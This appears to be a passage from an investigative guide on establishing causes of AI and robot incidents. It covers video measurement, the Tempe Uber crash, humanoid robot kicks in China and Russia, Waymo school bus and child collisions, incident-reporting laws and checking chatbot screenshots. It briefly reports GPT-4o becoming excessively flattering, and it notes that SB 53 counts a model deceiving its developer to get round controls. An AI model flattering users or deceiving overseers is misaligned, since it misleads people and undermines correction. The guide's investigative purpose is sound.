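If the assumed frame rate is 10 per cent too high, the calculated speed will also be 10 per cent too high, and any acceleration or braking will be 21 per cent too high, because acceleration depends on the square of the frame rate. Kokalarov and colleagues estimated the motorcycle's initial speed at 111.2 ± 3.0 km/h, assuming 15 frames per second. At a true rate of 14, the same frames would give 103.8 km/h, well outside that range. Without individual timestamps, the researchers decline to claim that the final figure is accurate.

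### Turning the picture into a plan

Lane marks at known distances are not always in the right place. A homography is a formula that converts points on a flat surface in a picture into positions on a map of that surface. If u and v are a point's horizontal and vertical positions in the picture, its position on the road is:

X = (au + bv + c) ÷ (gu + hv + 1)

Y = (du + ev + f) ÷ (gu + hv + 1)

The eight values a to h are constant for one camera position. Each reference point supplies two equations, one for X and one for Y, so four points are enough to find all eight values if no three points lie on one line. The corners of a parking bay or pedestrian crossing work well if the investigator knows its real dimensions. The points should surround the vehicle's path, since errors can grow quickly outside the area they enclose.

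If a vehicle moves along a straight line, a simpler version with three known points will do. Suppose marks at 0, 10 and 20 metres along a lane appear 0, 300 and 500 pixels along the same line in the picture. The formula is then X = 40q ÷ (1,500 − q), where X is the distance along the lane in metres and q is the distance in the picture in pixels. The first 10 metres take up 300 pixels and the next 10 only 200, because distant things look smaller. Assuming a constant 30 pixels per metre would put the last mark at 16.7 metres instead of 20.

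The formula also shows how precision declines with distance. One pixel covers 2.7 centimetres of road at the first mark, 6 centimetres at 20 metres and 24 centimetres at 80 metres. The last figure is less reliable because 80 metres is far beyond the outermost mark.

A homography can fail in several ways:

- The road isn't flat. A slope, a hump or a raised kerb puts points above or below the plane that the formula assumes.
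- The lens bends straight lines. The investigator must correct this first, usually by adjusting the picture until kerbs and building edges that are straight in reality look straight.
- The camera moves or zooms. Each frame then needs its own homography, with enough fixed reference points in view. A fixed camera, such as the security camera that filmed a Waymo car running over KitKat, a San Francisco cat, in 2025, avoids this problem.
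- The tracked point is above the road. The formula then places it too far from the camera.

The last error, treating a raised point as if it were on the road, is easy to make because a headlight or hubcap is often clearer than the bottom of a tyre. For a camera at height H and a point at height h, the calculated distance from the camera is too large by a factor of H ÷ (H − h). In an example from Kokalarov and colleagues, the camera is 6 metres up and the point is 0.85 metres above the road, so the factor is 1.17 and the calculated speed would be 17 per cent too high. Bystanders hold their phones much lower. With a phone at 1.6 metres, tracking the centre of a wheel 0.35 metres above the road would make the speed 28 per cent too high.

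A close fit doesn't prove that the mapping is right. Four reference points determine the mapping exactly, so they will fit even if someone measured one of them wrongly. To check the mapping, the investigator needs at least one more known point that wasn't used to calculate it. If the mapping puts that point, such as a drain cover, half a metre from its real position, distances nearby may be wrong by a similar amount.

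### Photogrammetry and 3D models

Photogrammetry means taking measurements from images, and a homography is one of its simplest tools. The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* also describes reverse projection, in which investigators return to the scene to take reference measurements. They can put the original camera, or a similar one, in the same position, match its view to a frame of the video, and move a marker until it covers the vehicle's wheel in the frame. They can then measure the marker's position on the ground directly, so the method also works on sloping roads.

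A full 3D model requires many overlapping pictures. In structure from motion, software finds the same corners and textures in several pictures, then calculates the camera positions and 3D points that best explain how those features shift between pictures. The pictures alone don't give the model's size, so someone has to supply a known length or surveyed points. A laser scanner measures distances directly. Newer methods, including neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, adjust a 3D model until it reproduces the original pictures, and can then show the scene from new viewpoints.

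Human choices affect the accuracy of these models. *3D scene reconstruction from body‐worn camera video using 3DF Zephyr* tested one program on 30 videos. For each control point, a researcher picked a spot where bricks met and marked it in at least four frames. Another person might have chosen slightly different pixels, especially on soft edges, but the study did not test this. It also used a single set of software settings, suited to large architectural features, so its accuracy results may not apply to a robot's hand or a bicycle wheel.

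In a finished animated reconstruction, the guessed parts can look as certain as the measured ones. If a camera recorded a robotaxi before and after it passed behind a van, the animator still has to draw the hidden part of its path. A smooth curve at constant speed is a guess, but viewers will see a car that didn't brake. Rendering the view from the driver's seat requires further assumptions about eye height, brightness and where the driver was looking.

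A careful investigator marks measured and assumed positions differently in a reconstruction and presents more than one version. If the car could have braked behind the van, one version should show that.

### The Tempe dashcam

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with its automated driving system engaged and a human operator in the driver's seat. A day later, Fortune (2018) reported that Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had said, based on the car's video, that the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether the automated system or a human was driving. She said Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway".

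The released dashcam video did not entirely support the chief's account. The road looked almost black and Herzberg seemed to appear suddenly, but another Fortune (2018) article pointed out that she was already in the middle of the road when the car hit her.

Footage from local people soon made the road look much brighter than it had in the dashcam video. Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) describes one such video, which the newspaper shot with a GoPro at the same time of night about a week later. This was a good reason to doubt the dashcam, but it didn't measure what a driver could see. Cameras adjust their own brightness, so a GoPro can make a dark road look too bright and a dashcam can make a lit road look too dark.

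Tempe police later commissioned a study of the lighting. It found two to three times as much light as a driver with normal vision needs to see colour and fine detail, and concluded that from 1,700 feet (about 520 metres) away the operator could have recognised a person crossing. The consultants could not explain why the dashcam video was so dark. They also concluded that every street lamp had been working, whereas investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recorded one of six as out. Both accounts agree that the lamps nearest the crash were working.

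The NTSB had the car's sensor data as well as its videos. It checked the speed and movement data from Uber's system against data from the Volvo's own recorders and found the two consistent. Its report supports the following timeline.

| Time before impact | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Camera facing the operator | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | Driving system's data | Radar first detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
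| 2.6 s | Driving system's data | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| About 2 s | Dashcam | Her shoes become visible |
| 1.2 s | Driving system's data | The system identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, as designed |
| About 1 s | Camera facing the operator | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | Driving system's data | The operator begins to steer |

The difference between 5.6 seconds and 2 seconds is enough to change the conclusion about whether a driver could have stopped in time. The NTSB's figures put the car about 108 metres from the point of impact at the first detection, and about 36 metres away when Herzberg became visible on the dashcam. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), so it would have needed about 22 metres to stop from nearly 45 miles per hour. A driver who first saw her at 36 metres would have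 had only about 0.7 seconds to react, compared with more than four seconds at 108 metres.

The evidence that a human could have seen her at that moment comes from the lighting study and from NTSB investigators, who visited at the same hours and found visibility "considerably greater" than in the video. The radar detection doesn't show this. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

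Volvo also simulated how its standard emergency braking, which was off while Uber's system was driving, would have responded. It ran 20 versions with different walking speeds and angles. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. But the NTSB report states these assumptions, and the 20 versions show the uncertainty much better than a single animation would.

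### How slow motion affects judgement

Investigators need slow motion to establish the order of events, but it can make an action look more deliberate. Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* describes experiments in which Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people surveillance footage of a real murder. When the researchers grouped the participants' verdicts into simulated juries, nearly four times as many juries voted unanimously for first-degree murder, which requires intent, if their members had watched in slow motion. The researchers think this happened because the person in the video seemed to have had more time to think. Showing the footage at both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it.

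*Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2022) found the effect again with four basketball fouls. Viewers rated how intentional each foul was, from 0 to 10, at normal, half and quarter speed. Ratings were higher at quarter speed than at normal speed, but half speed made no clear difference. The effect was modest, at 0.48 standard deviations in the planned sample of 40 people and 0.28 in all 102 participants. Slow motion raised ratings just as much among viewers who saw a label stating how much the clip had been slowed, so such a label is unlikely to solve the problem.

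Results for professional referees are mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion led football referees towards more severe penalties. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found no consistent bias among 80 elite English officials who judged 60 incidents. They called 53.8 per cent of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3 per cent at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow motion made them judge yellow-card offences less severely and red-card offences more severely. Every clip lasted six seconds, so the slow versions showed less of what happened before and after the contact, which may also have affected the judgements.

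Most viewers may not notice that a viral clip has been slowed by a tenth. Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, cite an experiment in which people's estimates of normal speed were off by up to 12 per cent.

These experiments all concerned human actions, so they don't show whether slow motion also makes a robot's movements look deliberate. In AI incidents, the clearest risk is misjudging the people involved, such as a safety operator who looks up one second before a crash. At quarter speed, that second lasts four seconds, and the operator can seem to have had plenty of time to brake.

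Football's rule-makers recommend slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence. Investigators can similarly use slowed footage to fill in the frame log, and then base any judgement about reaction time on the logged times.

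## Establishing whether an AI system caused the event

A frame log can show when a robot's foot left the ground and when it hit a child, but not what started the kick. The robot's software may have chosen it, an operator may have pressed a button that plays a stored movement, or someone off camera may have been controlling the leg directly. All three can look the same on video, so anyone who captions it "robot attacks child" is assuming that the software chose the kick.

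### Alternatives to autonomous action

Investigators need to consider six other explanations before they conclude that an AI system chose a harmful movement.

| Explanation | What happens | What may point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | A person in the vehicle steers, although the vehicle can drive itself | A figure behind the wheel, or a place where the company runs no driverless service |
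| Teleoperation | A person at a distance controls the movements directly | Someone nearby with a controller, or responses that lag by a human reaction time |
| Remote assistance | A distant person answers a question or suggests a path, and the machine keeps control of its own movement | A stop, a pause and a fresh start, with no visible change in the scene |
| Scripted routine | The machine plays a stored sequence of movements | The same sequence in other videos, or movements that take no account of where people are |
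| Mechanical failure | A joint, brake, battery or sensor fails | A limp or jerking limb, or a fault that an engineer finds afterwards |
| Another person's action | Someone pushes the machine, tampers with it or steps into its path | Footage from before the clip begins, or from another angle |

Several kinds of control can apply to one event. In a robot show, a programmer may have stored a kick in advance, an operator may choose when to play it, and trained software may keep the robot upright while it kicks. It helps to ask separately who or what chose the movement, decided when it would happen, and carried it out.

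In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in China kicked an engineer while it was copying human movements in real time. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) labels this an AI incident because the robot used algorithms to mimic the movements. It is reasonable to call the robot an AI system for that reason, but a reader who sees only the label could easily think the software decided to kick the engineer, when it was copying a person's kick.

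### Ranking the evidence

Visible signs are the weakest evidence of whether a person or an AI system was in control. A man holding a controller beside a robot may be steering it or may only be there to press the emergency stop. Dark windows and reflections can hide a car's driver.

The operator's statement is usually better evidence, because the operator should know what mode the machine was in. But the operator may also have to pay for the damage. A statement is more credible if it admits something embarrassing or gives details others can check, such as the time, the mode and the name of the person at the controls.

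Data that an owner can obtain and publish is even stronger evidence. Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which typically saves the speed, accelerator and brake use for about five seconds before a crash. US rules don't require these recorders to save whether driver assistance was on, but some manufacturers give owners a longer report that includes this. Unlike the photograph, such a report could have shown whether driver assistance was on in the Reno Cybertruck crash.

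Even then, "off at the time of impact" can mean two different things. In this invented extract, a car drifts off the left side of a road.

| Time before impact | Steering wheel position | Force from the driver's hands | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Straight | None | On |
| 1.6 s | 12° left | Slight, to the right | On |
| 1.4 s | 25° left | Strong, to the right | Off |
| 1.0 s | 10° left | Strong, to the right | Off |

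The wheel turned left while the driver was pulling right, so the driver did not start the turn. Either the driver assistance or a steering fault started it, and the driver's resistance then switched the assistance off. If the driver had pushed left before the wheel moved, the driver would have started the turn. In both cases, the manufacturer could truthfully say that the system was off when the car crashed. If the owner publishes the dashcam video with the whole report, outsiders can align the two at the moment of impact and check the order of events.

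The company's full logs can provide more evidence, and may include messages from remote staff. An investigator aligns the log's clock with the video, finds which mode the system was in at the critical moment, and traces the last command before the movement to its source. Comparing commands with movements can also reveal a mechanical failure. If the log contains a command for full braking but the video shows the car barely slowing, the fault may be in the brakes or the road surface.

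Logs record what a system did but only partly explain why. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents involving AI agents through a chain of three kinds of cause: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances it met, and its own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Investigating each kind of cause requires different records, and some of the framework also applies to other AI systems. Even with these records, investigators may not be able to determine the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had complete access to its own system but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

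The strongest findings come from records that a regulator or court has compelled a company to produce. The company no longer chooses which parts to release, and it can face penalties for a false answer. But it still made the records, so investigators should compare them with an independent source where one exists, as the NTSB did with the Uber and Volvo data in the Tempe crash. Compelled records also take months to arrive, and the public may see only a summary.

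### The Waymo on the golf course

In September 2025 a video showed a Waymo car driving erratically on a golf course. An X user who shared it on 27 September wrote that the car had nearly hit several golfers and that Tesla's Full Self-Driving "would never do such a thing". Lead Stories traced the video to a golf podcast's TikTok account, which credited an Instagram user.

Waymo replied on X that a human driver had been at the wheel, preparing for an event at the Penmar Golf Course in Los Angeles. Lead Stories adopted this explanation in its headline. It contacted the golf course staff several times but received no answer, so its finding relies only on Waymo's statement.

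Waymo's explanation that a person was driving the car to an event, where it would be on display, is plausible, since a driverless taxi has little reason to be on a fairway. The admission about its own driver was also mildly embarrassing, which makes it more credible, but Waymo had more to lose if people blamed the software. Its statement names a place and a purpose, so others could check it against the event's schedule, a photograph through the windscreen or the car's log. Until somebody does, "human driver, according to Waymo" is more accurate than "human driver".

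### The but-for test

Once investigators know what controlled a machine, they still have to establish what caused the harm. Lawyers commonly start with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The AI Incident Database has a practical version of this test, which is whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system.

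To apply the test, an investigator takes four steps:

1. State the harm precisely. "The ambulance arrived four minutes late" is testable, while "the robotaxi disrupted the rescue" is not.
2. Choose one factor to change, such as the car's presence, its speed or a remote worker's answer.
3. Decide what takes its place. An empty road, a careful human driver and a slower robotaxi are different comparisons and may give different results.
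4. Work out from the rest of the evidence what would then probably have happened.

A single event usually has several but-for causes. For example, a child who walks up to a robot and is kicked would not have been injured if the robot had not kicked, if the child had stayed away, or if a barrier had kept them apart. The but-for test doesn't rank these causes or assign blame.

The but-for test, which asks whether an event would have happened without a given factor, fails when two factors would each have been enough to cause it. Suppose two driverless cars stop on a road and either one alone would block an ambulance. Removing one car leaves the ambulance stuck behind the other, so the test implies that neither car caused the delay. The usual remedy is to consider what would have happened without both cars, or to ask whether each would have been enough alone.

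### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at the Urumqi Botanical Garden in Xinjiang, China. Zwiezen (2026), in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*, embeds a Reddit post of the clip, titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child". Citing the Shanghai Daily, he reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff were slow to react. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a Unitree G1.

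The robot was already performing martial arts moves when its foot hit the boy. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that he leaned in close and was caught during a spinning kick. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the robot picked out the boy and aimed at him, which an attack would have required.

Balance recovery is no better an explanation. A robot that is about to fall normally takes a quick step to get a foot under its weight, but the accounts mention no push or stumble that would have made this robot take one.

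A scripted routine explains the kick much more easily. Lim reports that such shows have become popular in China, that people program the humanoid robots' moves, and that robots like the G1 are still poor at detecting and avoiding sudden changes around them. He mentions another G1 that injured a child in March by swinging an arm during a dance. If a robot performs a stored spinning kick while a child is within reach, it hits the child without malfunctioning or making any decision.

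Some evidence also suggests that a person was controlling the robot. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that the boy's parents complained that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. This is a second-hand report in a Russian state outlet, and parents in the audience would not necessarily know how the robot worked. The Blaze noticed that the robot slowly backed off after the kick and inferred that somebody was probably controlling it "in some manner". But stepping back could also have been the next move in the routine or the robot's response to a stop command.

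The kick could have involved both a stored routine and a remote control, since an operator can start a stored kick with a button. Industry practice makes this more likely. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), quotes an amusement park manager who says that people with no experience can easily learn to run such robots with a remote control.

The best available explanation is therefore a stored kick that a person or a timer started while a child stood too close. The AI Incident Database's *Robotics* page correctly adds that the exact cause "was not established". The database's record lists both motion control and teleoperation systems among those allegedly implicated, which leaves both possibilities open.

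Other videos of the same show would help. If the robot kicks at the same point in each performance, at the same height and in the same direction, the boy's position played no part. If it turns towards different people at different times, either a person or the robot's own software must be selecting them. Investigators could then check the remote control's record of button presses to tell which.

China Newsweek reports that the venue had not put up a solid barrier and that many children were watching from close by. A fence placed beyond the reach of the robot's leg would have prevented the injury whether the kick came from a script, an operator or the robot's software.

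### An operator's account and a machine's label

In a less famous but more harmful case, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face on 12 November 2025, during a kindergarten visit to the Xiangyang Science and Technology Museum in Hubei, China. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The case became widely known only in August 2026.

The museum told reporters that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and "misoperated" the robot. In a slightly different account, republished by Yangcheng Evening News (2026), local officials told journalists that staff were testing and rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public, and failed to judge the safe distance before the robot kicked. In both accounts, a person was in charge of the robot. Misjudging the distance could mean starting the right movement with a child too near, while misoperating could mean starting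 the wrong movement.

OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), a machine-written entry, instead describes the robot's behaviour as "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The museum's statement is better evidence about control, because it came from somebody with direct knowledge and admitted a mistake, but it is not conclusive. The museum may benefit from blaming one operator if it wants to keep its robot show, and the girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records without receiving them. The museum's operating company later settled with the family on confidential terms, so there may never be a public finding.

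China Newsweek also describes a case from Chengdu in February 2026, when a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall suddenly left its preset path during a performance, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator. A scripted routine alone is a poor explanation for this. An operator's command, a navigation error or a mechanical fault could have changed the robot's path, and only its records or an inspection could show which.

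### The robot in the Saratov shop

In early September 2026, a video from Volga Electronics, a shop in Saratov, Russia, spread online. In it, a customer offers a humanoid robot his hand, gets no reaction and pushes it. The robot then takes up a fighting stance and throws out its arms and legs. Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* (2026) dates the event to the end of August.

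Many headlines said the robot attacked the man, and some articles described a series of blows. The Beijing News (2026) reported that he dodged and the robot did not hit him. The first check would be to look through the video frame by frame for contact, since without it the clip shows near harm at most.

SoloDuque (2026), in *¿Se «emberracaron» las máquinas?*, suggested that the robot may have made an abrupt automatic movement to regain its balance. The timing counts against this, because a robot must correct a serious loss of balance within about a second or it will fall. A standing robot is like an upright pole, which falls faster the further it leans. In a simple model, an uncorrected lean grows in proportion to cosh(t ÷ τ), where t is time, τ is the square root of h ÷ g, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. If h is 0.7 metres, τ is about 0.27 seconds,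 and a lean of one centimetre grows to about 21 centimetres in one second.

*Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (Monitor, 2026) and *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) both report that the robot did not react until seconds after the push. If that is correct, the robot had already recovered its balance, so the push can't have started the kick by knocking it off balance. Some of the later flailing could still be balance recovery, because the robot also had to stay upright after kicking.

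The robot's fighting stance suggests a stored martial arts routine, and the delay before the kick would have given someone off camera time to start it. Ameesha S points out that the video does not establish that the robot decided to retaliate, and reports that some viewers suspected remote control, though their suspicion is not evidence of an operator. To retaliate, the robot's own software would have had to detect the push, identify the man as its source and select a kick in response. No published log or statement supports any of these steps.

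Two details also suggest that the shop arranged the scene. Monitor reports that the shop published the video itself, and iXBT (2026) reports that a woman behind the counter showed almost no concern. Her calm is weak evidence, because she may have known the robot or been slow to notice. The shop's publication of the video is stronger evidence because it suggests a motive, though a shop may also publish a real accident because it is funny. There was no official comment by 3 September.

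The reports of what happened next also don't establish whether an AI system caused the event. Staff apparently switched the robot off, and the Beijing News reported that it had gone for a restart. People might switch off a robot after a software fault, after a routine started by accident, or at the end of a stunt.

An investigator would first identify the robot's model, because comparing its movements with Unitree-style demonstration videos would be of little use if it were a different model. If its sequence of punches and kicks then matched one supplied by the manufacturer, the robot would almost certainly have been running a stored routine. The investigator would still need the controller's records, or footage from a second camera showing the staff, to find out who or what started it.

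### The school bus investigation

The robot cases have only plausible explanations because nobody has published the records. More is known about a series of incidents in the United States involving Waymo cars and school buses. In one of them, a person hundreds of miles away was part of the cause.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the local television station WXIA broadcast a video of it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then turned right to avoid the front of the bus, turned left across it, and drove away along its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off, and passed both the arm that keeps children from walking too near the front of the bus and the stop arm that signals other traffic to wait.

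NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. The opening document lists one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. The agency had also been in touch with Waymo, and stated that the automated driving system was operating the car with no safety operator on board, which was more than the video could show.

The agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. This reasoning is sound, because if only one pass in ten was shown on television, for example, an average of nine would have happened before the first one shown.

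Evidence of other passes came from Austin, Texas, where school bus cameras record vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. The school district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in a letter that NHTSA published. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes the district's account of one pass, in which the car drove on "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle".

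Fixed cameras like these can reveal a pattern that a single bystander's video cannot. But the count of 19 passes doesn't give a rate. To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, an investigator would also need to know how often each waited for a stopped bus.

In early December, Waymo said it had found a software issue that contributed to the incidents and that nobody had been injured. NHTSA meanwhile sent the company detailed questions, with answers due by 20 January 2026. On 10 December, Waymo informed the agency of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. A recall here is a formal safety remedy that doesn't require the cars to go back to a workshop.

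Austin's school district reported further passes on 12 and 14 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the first. At about 7:55 am, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

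The car sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed while the car waited for an answer. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms and a vehicle behind it followed, without a crash.

On video, the car would appear to recognise the bus and wait, then drive on too soon. Footage from the street would not show the question or the answer, which are presumably known from Waymo's records. The automated driving system controlled the car's movement throughout, so this was remote assistance rather than teleoperation.

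Under the but-for test, the pass had at least two causes. If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have kept waiting. If the system had recognised the signals with enough confidence on its own, or had refused to pass an extended stop arm whatever the answer, the agent's mistake would have done no harm. Both the agent's mistake and a design that let one wrong answer override the signals the car had stopped for contributed to the event, so it would be incomplete to call it only human error or only a failure of autonomy.

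The five other vehicles that passed the bus may have influenced the Waymo car. A system that takes other traffic into account could treat passing cars as a sign that the road is open, and so could an agent watching through the car's cameras. The NTSB has not found that this happened. Even if it did, the other vehicles don't excuse the Waymo car, because each pass created its own danger.

The January pass does not show that the December recall failed, because the recall dealt with software and a person gave the wrong answer. The Atlanta car also stopped before driving on, but NHTSA did not mention a remote agent in its description of that event, so the two events may have had different causes. When the NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026, it did not state whether the car in the January pass had the updated software, and it was still working to determine the probable cause.

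### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. This time NHTSA learned of the event from the company rather than from television. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation the day the report arrived.

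NHTSA first described the girl as running across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a more precise account, drawing on video from a school security camera and the Waymo car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately.

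Whether an SUV is double-parked or waiting in a queue could affect what a careful driver should expect. Children often climb out of cars queuing outside a school, so a driver passing such a queue has reason to slow down further.

The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. At a steady 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The Waymo car was well under the limit where it hit the girl, but it may have been slightly over the 15 mph limit moments earlier, unless it was still accelerating after its turn. NHTSA planned to examine how the system behaves around schools, including whether it keeps to posted limits.

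Whether the driving system caused the collision depends heavily on what the system is compared with. The NTSB's account doesn't give the distance at which the girl came into view, so the table below assumes six metres. It also assumes that the child stays in the car's path and that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.3 seconds for a machine or one second for an attentive person.

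| Speed | Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.3 s | 2.3 m | Hits the child at about 5 mph |
| 17 mph | 1 s | 7.6 m | Hits the child at 17 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.3 s | 1.3 m | Stops after 2.8 m |
| 10 mph | 1 s | 4.5 m | Stops after 5.9 m |

The machine in this example makes the collision much less severe than a person driving at the same speed would. Its choice of speed is also a but-for cause of the collision, because anyone driving at 10 miles per hour would have avoided it. Both statements are true, so a company and its critics can each pick the one they prefer. An investigator should state the comparison along with the conclusion.

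Remote assistance was also involved here, but only after the impact. An agent in Novi called the emergency number and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. A bystander who began filming at that point would have recorded a movement guided by a person, even though the driving system had handled the collision without human help.

### What companies must report

The two Waymo cases reached NHTSA by different routes mainly because only one was a crash. Three sets of rules now require companies to report certain events involving AI, and each leaves large gaps.

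| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 | Companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving systems or certain driver assistance | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for some lesser ones | Data on individual crashes, with redactions |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive events | No duty to publish individual reports |
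| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |

The Standing General Order covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report crashes that involve, for example, a death, a trip to hospital or a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems monthly if the crashes cause more than $1,000 of property damage.

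The report on the two Waymo cars in the Phoenix car park came from data that NHTSA publishes regularly. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the written description, the software version and whether the car was operating within its design limits. A redacted entry may therefore confirm that a crash happened but omit the details that would explain it. The order also doesn't cover events without a crash, such as the school bus passes. Other duties can fill part of that gap, because manufacturers must report safety defects they have identified and answer NHTSA's formal questions.

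Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "serious incidents", which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must investigate the incident and report it to the authority in the country where it happened. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which protects evidence that an ordinary software update could destroy.

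The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 73 to apply. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems, in some cases until August 2028, so the article's practical effect depends on which date applies to a given system. Article 73 will produce few reports about robotaxis in any case, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation. Reports also may not explain incidents well. Ezell and colleagues found that a 2025 draft of the EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" without describing how to carry one out.

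California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its "critical safety incidents" are extreme: loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also give the public a way to submit them. The law exempts the reports from public records requests.

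None of the three rules would have required a public report on the kick in Urumqi or the robot in Saratov, because both incidents happened outside the rules' jurisdictions. A similar kick in California would normally fall outside NHTSA's order, because a show robot is not a road vehicle, and outside SB 53, because such a robot seldom runs on a model large enough for that law to cover. Workplace or product safety law might still apply.

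## Verifying screenshots and transcripts of AI systems

When a chatbot or software agent misbehaves, the evidence is usually text, such as a screenshot of a conversation, command-line output or a link to a shared chat. Most methods for checking footage don't apply to it, because they involve matching streets to a map, measuring shadows or comparing recordings from other cameras. Forging a screenshot of a chat takes little more than editing the web page before capturing it.

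Repeating the prompt may not show whether a screenshot or transcript is genuine. Chatbot output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and companies often update or withdraw models. Unseen settings or earlier chats may also have affected the original answer.

The conversation or post shown in a screenshot usually exists, or once existed, on a company's servers, along with a time and an account. Most of the work of verification is tracing the screenshot back to that record.

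### From the screenshot to the record

If the screenshot shows a public post, the investigator searches the platform for an exact phrase from it and the account's name. If the search finds nothing, someone may have deleted the post, so the investigator also checks web archives and looks for replies before calling the screenshot a forgery.

If the screenshot shows a private chat, the investigator asks the user for a share link and the full conversation. The user can also open the chat on a video call, reload the page and scroll down from the first message. Reloading removes simple edits to the page, because the browser fetches the text from the company again. ChatGPT users can also export their data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the export lists the IDs of each shared link and its conversation, which the investigator can compare with the link.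 But the user could edit the export, so it is supporting evidence at best.

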